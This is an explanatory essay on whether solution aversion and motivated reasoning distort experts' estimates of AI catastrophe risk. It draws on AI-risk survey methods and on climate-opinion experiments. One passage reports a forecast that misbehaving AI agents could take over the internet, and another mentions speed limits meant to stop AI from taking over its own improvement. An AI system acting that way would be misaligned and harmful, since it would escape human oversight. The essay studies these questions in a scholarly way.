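# Solution aversion and expert judgement of AI risk

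## The suspicion, and what AI risk surveys ask

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem exists or is serious because one dislikes the remedy it seems to call for. Psychologists coined the term while studying why people reject findings on matters such as climate change, but it also applies readily to experts on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these experts think advanced AI could well end in catastrophe, while others think this very unlikely. Several of the measures under discussion would seriously harm their own field.

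Two hypothetical researchers have read the same papers and watched the same AI systems at work. One loathes the idea of a government forcing laboratories to stop training new models, while the other could live with it. When a survey asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction, the first answers 1% and the second answers 10%. The suspicion is that the first researcher's dislike of a pause lowered their answer. But the low estimate may instead explain the dislike, since someone who honestly puts the risk at 1% has good reason to oppose a costly pause. The higher answer could also be the distorted one. A researcher who distrusts large technology companies might welcome a pause for that reason and come to believe in the danger that would justify it. This is solution attraction, in which liking a remedy increases belief in the problem.

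Aversion and attraction are both forms of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants influences their thinking alongside the evidence. People look for flaws in unwelcome arguments, accept welcome ones with little scrutiny, and usually sincerely believe the conclusions they reach. Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning when the aim is to keep one's standing in a group or one's self-image. There are such groups in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

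### Risk estimates and timelines

A risk estimate is the probability an expert gives to a stated bad outcome from AI. The choice of outcome matters a good deal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. A timeline is an expert's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Elicitation is how a survey obtains either number, including the wording and order of the questions, the incentives for answering, and the way the organisers combine the answers into one.

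Many of the figures in public debate come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. The research group behind it has run nearly the same survey four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the organisers randomly assign respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. In the plainest version, respondents give the probability that progress in AI will bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version specifies a cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI systems, and a third adds a limit of 100 years. All respondents also answer a separate question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as the example.

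The timeline questions cover two milestones, machines that outperform people at every task and the automation of every job. Some respondents see a number of years and give the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by then. Others see a probability and give the number of years. AI Impacts found that the two milestones drew very different answers, even though they sound much alike.

The news site VentureBeat reported that respondents also gave their timeline forecasts assuming that science continues undisrupted. A long compulsory pause would presumably count as a disruption, so a researcher who expects one can ignore it when giving a date. The extinction questions don't include this assumption, so each respondent has to account for their own guess about what governments will do.

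That guess can matter more than any view about the technology. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 20% without a pause and 4% with one. If the first thinks a pause has a 75% chance of happening, their overall estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. If the second gives it a 25% chance, theirs is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 20% = 16%. The second reports twice the risk, though the two disagree only about politics. A conditional estimate, which gives the probability under a stated assumption such as "no new AI law passes", removes this ambiguity.

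The way answers are pooled also affects the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the plain extinction question. A minority who answer 80% or 90% can raise the mean well above the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked. The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts cites a result by Karger and colleagues, who showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". The extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts knows of only one instance of this effect and doubts that it would hold up widely. Still, wording and format can change answers a great deal, which makes the influence of a disliked remedy harder to detect.

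### Who counts as an expert

The 2023 survey defined experts as people who had published in six leading venues for AI research. Its organisers wrote to about 20,000 of them and offered payment. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid disproportionately attracting people who were worried about AI. About 15% responded. These respondents know how to build machine-learning systems, but most have not studied what such systems will lead to. AI Impacts reports that only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

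Some experts refuse invitations to take these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took the "doomer" point of view. If sceptics refuse more often than worriers, the pooled estimate will be too high, whatever the experts think of the remedies.

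Other surveys choose their respondents differently. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government a single open question, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as a guide to how researchers see the risks, not as predictions. An open question like this doesn't produce a risk estimate, but it shows which worries come to mind unprompted.

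Some well-known individuals have also given numbers in public. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that current AI is built on. Such lists are vivid but hard to use, because the people on them did not all answer the same question.

A public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk shows how much survey results depend on who answers. The organisers adapted the 2023 extinction question for their audience, and before the event began the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to come, which probably accounts for much of the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists other differences, including the use of answer bands, more than two years of further progress in AI, and the addition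 of the word "unimpeded" to the question.

### Why anyone uses the figures

There is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check a probability of extinction, and AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough. It defends them by arguing that policy cannot wait for better ones. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it carefully, it is acting on a guess about how large the harms and benefits will be. The pooled guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be more accurate than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide.

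Officials do think in these terms when a survey question is put that way. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked US national security practitioners about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put it at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. When officials decide by a threshold, a modest distortion in expert estimates can have a large effect. An official who would stop at 10% carries on if the experts say 8%. If the experts would have said 12% had they not disliked the idea of a pause, the official has made the wrong choice by his or her own standard.

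Companies use forecasts for the same purpose, and timelines matter to them at least as much as risk estimates. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The forecast is part of the case for slowing down that he made to governments and the rest of the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

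### The remedies

A remedy is any measure that somebody proposes against AI risk. The main ones are:

- A pause: governments forbid the training of more powerful models for a time.
- Pacing: companies and governments slow the rate of progress without stopping it.
- Limits on computing power: a developer may use only so much computation to train a model.
- Chip export controls: a government keeps the most advanced AI chips from rival states.
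- Licensing: a developer needs official permission to train or release a powerful model.
- Liability: a developer pays for the harm its models do.
- Outside evaluation: independent testers examine models, sometimes with the access of an employee.
- Transparency rules: a developer must disclose its risk assessments and report incidents.
- Safety research: companies and funders put more money and staff into keeping AI under control.

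These remedies differ greatly in how they would affect AI researchers. More safety research requires no sacrifice from most of them and pays some of their salaries, while a pause could end a project someone has worked on for years. One person can therefore hate one remedy and be keen on another. The extinction questions don't mention any remedy, so dislike of a remedy can affect the answer only if the respondent connects the danger with a particular one unprompted.

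A costly measure, slowing AI development, comes to mind more readily now than it did when the surveys began. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* sets out the argument that safety work takes time, and that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe. In the autumn of 2026, proposals to slow down also came from within the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The Trump administration had already rejected calls for a slowdown, as Hendrix (2026) reported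 in October in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

Amodei remains against a pause, which the November essay calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of 10–25% for Amodei, so a person can reject a remedy and still report a large risk. One case is weak evidence about experts in general, though, and the slower pace Amodei favours would leave Anthropic in business.

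### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case against the published estimates runs like this:

1. People discount problems whose remedies they dislike.
2. Experts do so too.
3. The remedies for AI risk threaten the interests or the identity of many AI experts.
4. The survey answers of AI experts show the resulting pattern, with lower risk estimates from those who most dislike the remedies.

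Therefore the published estimates are distorted, and anyone who uses them should correct them.

Put this way, the argument implies that the true danger is greater than the surveys suggest. The opposite argument is at least as common in public. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes critics who think AI companies talk up the danger to make their products look powerful, or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander replies that experts without company ties are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a fair answer to the charge of profiteering, but a weaker one to solution attraction in general, since people can like a remedy for reasons unrelated to money.

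Experiments are the best evidence on whether people discount problems whose remedies they dislike. The experimenter describes the same problem to two randomly formed groups, but proposes a welcome remedy to one and an unwelcome remedy to the other. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce in how serious they think the problem is, the remedy caused the difference, because the groups' beliefs did not differ systematically beforehand. Attempts to repeat the result count for as much as the first success. Registered reports, studies whose plan a journal accepts before anyone collects the data, are especially useful because the journal publishes them even if they find no effect.

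Testing whether experts behave the same way requires studies that give specialists and lay people the same task, or that compare people with more and less training. The answer is hard to guess, because training might help people notice when they are arguing for what they want to be true, or it might just make them better at arguing.

What a researcher stands to lose from the remedies depends mostly on facts about their salary, shares, research grants and career, and, for identity, on how they see their own work. An employer's name is a poor guide to this. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. Few people would have predicted this request from where the signatories worked, although it was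 for the means to slow down and not yet for a slowdown.

To look for this pattern in survey answers, researchers need both risk estimates and views on particular remedies from the same respondents. A correlation between the two would be only a start, because a low risk estimate is a sensible reason to oppose an expensive remedy. To tell whether opposition to a remedy lowers the risk estimate or the reverse, researchers would have to vary the remedy respondents have in mind, or follow the same people as their interests change.

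Even if all four premises held, we would still need to know the direction and size of the correction, and the size depends on how the survey pools its answers. If the median is 5%, a respondent who would honestly say 3% but writes 1% does not change it. Dislike of a remedy lowers the median only when it moves answers from at or above the median to below it, whereas every lowered answer reduces the mean.

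## What solution aversion is, and what only looks like it

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, researchers at Duke University, gave solution aversion its name. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), they suggested that people who doubt an alarming scientific finding may be reacting against the solutions that go with it rather than the problem itself. Campbell says in Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014) that the term names something motivated reasoning theory had already suggested in general terms.

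Nobody can observe a motivation directly, so a causal definition of solution aversion is easier to test. It compares how likely or severe the same person would judge a problem to be, given the same evidence, if only the remedy they associate with it changed. Solution aversion occurs when disliking the remedy lowers their belief in the problem, and solution attraction occurs when liking the remedy raises it.

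An experimenter can't run both versions on one person, because the first answer would influence the second, so experiments compare randomly formed groups. Suppose one group of AI researchers reads a summary of the evidence on AI risk followed by a proposal for a pause, and their mean estimate is 6%. Another group reads the same summary followed by a proposal to fund more safety research, and their mean is 10%. The four-point gap could come from aversion to the pause, attraction to the funding, or both. To tell which, the experimenter needs a third group that reads only the summary. If their mean is 10%, the pause lowered belief, and if it is 6%, the funding raised it. This baseline is imperfect, since some researchers will think of a pause unprompted.

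The gap also has to depend on what people think of the remedy. If researchers who like the idea of a pause also drop to 6%, dislike can't be the reason. Solution aversion should therefore produce an interaction effect, in which reading about the pause lowers opponents' estimates more than supporters'.

### Effects that are easy to confuse with it

Self-interest can make someone oppose a remedy without changing what they believe about the danger. A researcher with shares in an AI company may campaign against a pause while privately putting the risk of catastrophe at 15%. Self-interest leads to solution aversion only if it also lowers that estimate. Solution aversion can also occur without self-interest. A retired professor with nothing to lose may hate the idea of governments telling scientists what to work on, and may come to doubt the danger for that reason.

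Identity-protective reasoning is closer to solution aversion, and the two can occur together, but it need not involve the remedy. In a laboratory where colleagues laugh at talk of extinction, a junior researcher might persuade herself to lower her estimate of the risk from 10% to 2% without having any opinion about a pause. But if opposition to regulation unites the group, dislike of the remedy and loyalty to the group could both lead her to lower her estimate. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to change only the remedy and keep the group's view of the problem the same.

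People also push back when they feel pressured, which psychologists call reactance. Someone who already favours outside testing of AI models may still resent an open letter declaring that every laboratory must submit to it at once, and may start looking for flaws in its argument. The tone causes this reaction, so a politer letter proposing the same remedy should not provoke it. A politer letter would make no difference to solution aversion, which is a reaction to the remedy itself.

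Finally, respondents can misreport their beliefs. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% might write 1% because campaigners will use the survey average to argue for new laws. The researcher still believes 10% and will act on it in private. Researchers on climate opinion have tried to get around such misreporting with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of the respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.0 on the shorter list and 2.3 on the longer one, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used this method in Germany and the United States and suggests that some people hide their doubts from ordinary surveys. AI researchers might hide either high or low estimates, depending on which their colleagues would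 disapprove of.

### A low estimate can be the reason for the dislike

Campbell argued that a proposed solution logically "should not influence one’s belief in the problem" (quoted in Duke University, *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, 2014). This is true of a remedy considered in isolation. In a public debate, however, people also know who is proposing the remedy and have some idea whether governments will adopt it, and their view of the problem affects their view of the remedy. A survey can therefore find that people who give low risk estimates also tend to dislike the remedies, even if no respondent is biased.

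The most obvious alternative to solution aversion is reverse causation, where people oppose a policy because they think the risk is low. Suppose everyone agrees that a pause would remove four-fifths of the risk and is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% expects a reduction of 16 points and supports the pause, while someone who puts it at 1% expects a reduction of 0.8 points and opposes it. The break-even point is 6.25%, because four-fifths of 6.25 is 5. Respondents will oppose the pause if their estimate is below that figure and support it otherwise, even though they all have the same values and none of them has distorted the evidence.

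According to *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism*, earlier research has found that concern about an environmental problem strongly influences which policies people want. The same is presumably true of AI. This reverse causation and solution aversion can also reinforce each other. Someone who starts with a low estimate of the risk might oppose a pause, spend a year arguing against it, and then find the case for danger even weaker than before.

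Random assignment deals with reverse causation. The other innocent explanations are harder to remove, because they can operate inside an experiment too.

### Distrust of the messenger

A warning is stronger evidence when its source would be unlikely to give it if nothing were wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that some dangerous flaw in AI systems is real. A disinterested source then raises the alarm, which the researcher believes it would do with probability 0.9 if the flaw were real and 0.3 if it were not. In 100 such cases, the flaw would be real in 20, and the source would raise the alarm in 18 of those. The source would also raise 24 false alarms in the other 80 cases. So 18 of the 42 alarms would be correct, and the researcher's estimate should rise from 20% to 43%.

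Suppose instead that the source is a campaign group that wants a pause whether or not the problem is real. The researcher thinks it too would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 if the problem were real, but with probability 0.7 if it were not. There are still 18 correct alarms, but now there are 56 false ones, so the probability that the problem is real is 18 out of 74, or 24%, and the warning has hardly changed the researcher's estimate. Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 for the disinterested source and 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, for the campaigners.

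Opponents of a remedy are probably quicker than its supporters to think that its advocates would want it whether or not the problem was real. If so, the opponents end up at 24% and the supporters at 43%, even though both started at 20% and heard the same warning. By the same arithmetic, a warning from an unlikely source should raise the estimate a lot. If a known opponent of regulation would raise the alarm with probability 0.5 when the problem is real and 0.05 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the estimate should rise from 20% to 71%.

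According to Physics Today, the journalist Andrew Revkin complained in 2011 that campaigners and some scientists were mixing basic climate science with their preferred energy policies, sometimes in a single sentence. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira also worried that people were presenting policy prescriptions as scientific conclusions. A listener who hears the two together has some reason to discount the science. In AI, the suspicion often falls on the companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares their executives with the tobacco bosses of the 1950s, who fended off regulation by calling for more research, and argues that warnings about existential risk are the AI executives' new strategy. A reader who accepts this will give little weight to a company's warning, even if it is sincere.

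The discount is sound judgement if the researcher chose 0.7 after watching the group raise a string of false alarms. If the researcher chose 0.7 instead of 0.3 because the warning was unwelcome, solution aversion is operating through distrust. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) gives some reason to favour the charitable reading. Its participants at first showed a partisan bias in how they used information from different sources, but with feedback they learned to trust the credible sources regardless of party. They learned less well when they were more uncertain about the sources' reliability. Experts on AI catastrophe lack such feedback because no one can tell them afterwards which forecasters of extinction were right, so distrust that began as a reasonable guess can persist for years without correction.

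### Remedies that people expect

Two researchers who agree that the risk is 20% without a pause and 4% with one will still give different overall estimates if they disagree about how likely a pause is. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of a pause lowers the overall estimate by 1.6 points.

This can also produce a correlation with dislike. Opponents who expect a pause soon have more reason to speak out than those who think it will never happen. The most vocal opponents would then report the lowest risks simply because they expect a pause. The correlation could equally be reversed if supporters of a pause are hopeful about its chances and so report a lower risk than they otherwise would.

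The same thing can happen in an experiment. Reading about a proposed pause may make it seem more likely. If an honest respondent comes to think the chance of a pause is 50% rather than 25%, their risk estimate falls from 16% to 12%, however they feel about pauses. The fall should be largest among people who think a pause would work. These people are more often supporters of a pause, so the effect could partly hide solution aversion among opponents. Asking for a conditional estimate avoids this problem.

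### Two readings of "serious"

In many studies, participants rate how serious a problem is instead of estimating a probability, and they may take that as a question about whether the problem is worth the cure. Someone with a sore tooth may say it isn't that bad when told the treatment is a root canal, but agree it is quite bad when offered a painkiller, even though he hasn't changed his mind about how much it hurts.

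An AI researcher could do the same. She might believe throughout that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but call the risk serious when the proposed remedy is more money for safety research and not serious when it is a ten-year ban on training new models. On a scale from 1 to 7, this would look exactly like solution aversion. A question about the probability of a named event is much less open to this problem, which is an advantage of the extinction questions that AI Impacts asks researchers. Its question about "extremely bad outcomes" is somewhat more open to it, because respondents must decide what counts as extremely bad.

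### The dispute over motivated reasoning

Critics have also questioned the whole literature on motivated reasoning, because people who reject unwelcome evidence may be doing what an honest reasoner with their prior beliefs should do. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this problem to Koehler (1993) and cite later discussions by Druckman and McGrath (2019) and by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020). Druckman and McGrath reviewed the evidence on climate opinion and argued that it fits equally well with a theory in which people try to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible.

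Two people can judge the quality of the same study differently even when neither has any wish about the answer. For example, two AI researchers read a study that reports a dangerous flaw in AI systems. Beforehand, one thinks the flaw is 80% likely to exist and the other thinks it is 20% likely. Both think there is an even chance that the study is good. A good study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a poor one 50% of the time. After reading it, the worried researcher should think the study is 60% likely to be good, and the sceptic only 34%. (For the sceptic, a good study would report the flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and a poor one with probability 0.5, and 0.26 / 0.76 is 34%.) Both also learn from the study, as the worried researcher's belief in the flaw rises to 90% and the sceptic's to 37%.

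In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand apply this criticism to two common experimental designs, which they call Outcome Switching and Party Cues. In Outcome Switching, participants judge a study whose methods are always the same but whose conclusion either suits their politics or doesn't. In Party Cues, they judge identical information endorsed by either their own side or the opposing side. Experimenters assign the versions at random, so any difference in judgement comes from the version. But to conclude that political motivation caused the difference, they have to assume that the version affects judgement only through motivation. Statisticians call this assumption excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that it often fails, because changing the conclusion or endorsement also changes how plausible the information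 is given a participant's prior beliefs.

Experiments on solution aversion switch the remedy instead of the conclusion. This is an improvement because the claim about the problem stays the same, but the objection still applies. If a text predicts severe warming and then calls for a carbon tax, readers get a hint about its author's politics, and those who distrust that kind of author will discount the prediction. Participants may also infer from a modest, cheap remedy that the danger is modest too.

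The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, offers grounds for replying to the critics that prior beliefs may themselves be products of motivated reasoning. If people weigh evidence to suit their group, then after some years their priors will suit the group as well. An apparently honest response to a prior may therefore be the latest in a long series of motivated ones. Kahan agrees that many published tests are worthless. For example, a test proves nothing by showing that people don't change their minds when they read opposing evidence, because they may have lowered their confidence a little or already known the evidence. Researchers also can't compare how liberals react to evidence that nuclear power is safe with how conservatives react to evidence of climate change, because the two bodies of evidence may not be equally strong.

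Kahan recommends a test that gives everyone the same evidence and changes only its political stakes. Kahan and colleagues did this with a film of a political protest, and viewers disagreed about whether the protesters had used violence against onlookers. This design is better than most, but a critic can still reply that viewers have honest expectations about how different kinds of protesters behave and use them to interpret an unclear scene.

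Another approach gets an impartial benchmark by having some people judge a study before they know its result. *Of preferences and priors* did this in four experiments with 4,010 participants. Some rated the quality of a politically relevant study blind, and others rated the same study knowing its result. The analysis also modelled what participants wanted to be true separately from what they already believed, and found that each independently biased the ratings. This partly answers the objection, because prior beliefs alone didn't account for the difference. However, it depends on measuring those beliefs well, because a crude measure would make some of their influence look like the effect of preference.

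The best reply to the critics is an experiment in which an unbiased reasoner could not learn from the messages whether their source was truthful. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, refugees, gun laws and climate change. For each question, participants gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below that figure. The message came at random from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and participants estimated how likely it was that the source was the truthful one.

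Suppose a participant guesses that 80% of climate scientists agree on some point, and the message says the true figure is higher. She has already said that the figure is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so neither the message nor her prior gives her any evidence about which source sent it. Yet participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between. Thaler found the same pattern a year later with new participants and a preregistered plan.

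Thaler describes the bias by adding a term to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. With beliefs written as the logarithm of the odds, the rule becomes

new belief = old belief + weight of the evidence + *φ* × *m*,

where *m* is how much more attractive one conclusion is than the other and *φ* is how susceptible the person is to such attractions. An honest reasoner has a *φ* of zero. In the experiment the evidence has no weight, so any shift from the old belief has to come from the last term. In the same notation, solution aversion means that *m* changes when the remedy does.

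Nine points is a moderate effect. For probabilities near 50%, it is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.2 for a welcome message and dividing them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one. If an AI researcher whose unbiased estimate would be 10% discounted the odds once by this factor, the estimate would fall to 8.5%. Discounting ten separate arguments in the same way would bring it below 2%. A small bias in each judgement could therefore add up to a large one overall, though nobody knows whether researchers discount arguments about AI risk by this much or whether the discounts compound in this way.

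Real information rarely comes in the form Thaler's design uses, so Little and Nunnari tried to keep the rigour while using realistic material. They relied on the principle that the order in which information arrives should not affect an honest reasoner's final belief. In their first experiment, participants read arguments about real US ballot propositions and learned, either before or after the arguments, which party's members tended to support each proposition. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, an endorsement should have more effect when it comes first, but it did not.

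The second experiment randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. When participants knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue is more likely to trigger motivated reasoning than partisanship alone is. They speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. AI researchers who debate regulation in public are in a somewhat similar position, though the participants in these experiments weren't specialists.

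The first experiment found no effect, but that doesn't refute Thaler's result. Little and Nunnari deliberately chose propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, so most participants probably had no strong wish for them to be true or false. Americans have taken sides on Thaler's topics for years. A test based on the order of information would also miss a motive that people already had, because it would distort their reading whatever the order. Together, the experiments make it hard to deny that motivated reasoning exists, but they suggest that it is smaller and depends more on the situation than many older studies implied.

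None of these experiments tested dislike of a remedy as the motive. Merola argues more generally in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a valid test has to manipulate the motivation itself, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

### What a study has to do

To show solution aversion, and not one of its lookalikes, a study should meet these conditions:

- The experimenter decides at random which remedy each person reads about, and measures their attitudes to the remedies well beforehand. This rules out reverse causation.
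- Everyone gets the same evidence from the same source, and the remedy reveals nothing about that source. One way is to tell participants openly that a computer picked the remedy at random from a list.
- The question asks for the probability of a stated event, on a stated assumption about whether governments adopt the remedy. This deals with expected remedies and with the two meanings of "serious".
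- One group reads about no remedy, so that the experimenter can tell aversion from attraction.
- Participants have a reason to answer honestly, such as anonymity or, where the truth will come out, a reward for accuracy.
- Belief falls more among people who dislike the remedy than among people who don't mind it.

Testing the last condition takes many more participants. An experimenter can compare two remedies with two groups, but to find out whether the difference between the remedies is larger among opponents than among supporters, the experimenter has to split each group in two and compare the differences. If the four groups are the same size and answers vary equally within each, the margin of error for this interaction effect is twice that for the simple difference. Getting the same precision therefore takes four times as many participants, for example 800 instead of 200.

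## The experiments that introduced the idea

Psychologists showed long before 2014 that people resist unwelcome findings, but the early experiments didn't show whether people were resisting the problem or the remedy. In 1987 Ziva Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. According to Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), the danger was fibrocystic disease, a breast condition. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reports that women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious.

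In Kunda's experiment, a woman who drank six cups of coffee a day had reason to hope the article was wrong both because she didn't want to be ill and because she didn't want to give up coffee. Only the second reason would be solution aversion, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Other forerunners involved no remedy. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, and the people hoping for green stared at it much longer before they accepted the result. Jemmott and colleagues had also invented an enzyme deficiency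 for an experiment in 1986. Sherman and colleagues report that people who thought they had it rated it as less serious than people who thought they didn't.

### Geoengineering instead of emission limits

Dan Kahan's team came closer by changing the remedy. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports an experiment they ran in the summer of 2011. They gave about 3,000 people in the United States and England the same alarming article, which they had assembled from real climate papers. It warned that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so the emission limits under discussion would not prevent a string of disasters.

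Before the article, everyone read one of three versions of a news story. In one, a fictional academy of scientists called for even stricter emission limits. In another, the same academy called for investment in geoengineering, large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that remove carbon from the air. The control group read a version about who should pay for traffic lights, which offered no climate remedy. The team dropped 171 people who finished in under six minutes and analysed the other 2,829.

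Kahan and colleagues sorted participants by their values. Hierarchical individualists accept social rank, dislike government interference and tend to dismiss environmental risks. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and collective action, and tend to take such risks seriously. The two groups disagreed less about whether the article was sound after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher after reading about geoengineering (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers around the average). Egalitarian communitarians, who usually believe the science, rated it 0.20 lower, becoming a little more sceptical when it came with a remedy they liked less.

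The traffic-light group's results make it harder to conclude that geoengineering reduced disagreement. The two sides disagreed over the article about as much after the geoengineering story as after the traffic-light story, which offered no remedy. Among Americans, the story about emission limits widened the split beyond that baseline. The gap between the two sides in their concern about climate change itself did not differ significantly from one story to another. On average, readers of the geoengineering story were slightly more concerned than readers of the traffic-light story, by 0.13 standard deviations, which counts against the fear that talk of a technical fix makes people complacent.

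The stories differed in their pictures as well as their remedies. The one on emission limits had photographs of smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the one on geoengineering had artists' impressions of new machines. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment rested on a false premise because the geoengineering story misrepresented mainstream scientific opinion. The fictional academy recommended geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits, whereas the team called it a supplement to them in its own summary. The team's journal version, *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), came out a few months after Campbell and Kay's paper.

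### Four studies at Duke

Campbell and Kay wanted to explain why American Republicans doubt climate science so much more than Democrats do. They proposed that the doubt comes from Republicans' objection to the best-known solutions, above all government regulation, whereas some researchers had suggested that the two parties differ in how much they fear the problem. People like their factual beliefs to fit their moral ones, so accepting that a disaster is coming is uncomfortable for someone who rejects the only solution on offer, and denying the disaster removes that discomfort.

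Study 1 was a survey of 189 people, not an experiment. About 60% of Republicans agreed with the climate science, compared with 81% of Democrats. Republicans expected solutions to climate change to harm the economy (an average rating of −0.42), while Democrats expected them to help it (+0.55). People who expected more harm tended to be more sceptical of the science. Campbell and Kay concluded that Republican scepticism may be partly due to a conflict between free-market values and the usual solutions.

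Their figures allow a rough estimate of how large that part could be. The parties' average ratings of how likely it is that humans are causing climate change were 1.2 standard deviations apart (4.83 against 6.49), but their ratings of economic harm were only about 0.5 apart. In the usual linear analysis, expected harm could then account for at most 44% of the gap in belief, and only if it predicted belief perfectly within each party. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3, it would account for about 13%. Belief in free markets differed more between the parties, by about one standard deviation, so it could account for more of the gap, but it is a general outlook rather than a dislike of any particular remedy. A survey also can't rule out reverse causation.

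Study 2 made the idea famous. In it, 81 Democrats and 40 Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Campbell and Kay then randomly assigned each participant one of two proposed policies to evaluate. One emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation, and the other emphasised the free market, for example through innovative green technology. Participants counted as agreeing with the science if they expected temperatures to rise by at least the stated amount. Duke University reported that 22% of Republicans agreed after reading about regulation and 55% after reading about the free market. The policy made no difference to whether Democrats agreed.

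Study 3 tested reactions to air pollution that damages the lungs, and all 120 participants were Republicans. Campbell and Kay measured how strongly each of them believed in free markets and again paired the problem with either a government remedy or a market-friendly one. The stronger a participant's belief in free markets, the more the market-friendly remedy increased acceptance of the science compared with the government one. Solution aversion predicts this interaction effect, and party loyalty doesn't easily explain it, because everyone in the study belonged to the same party. Campbell told VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership". But the strongest believers in free markets may also be the most loyal Republicans, in which case loyalty could still explain the result. The study was also small for its purpose, because it had only three times as many Republicans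 as Study 2, and estimating an interaction effect with the same precision takes four times as many.

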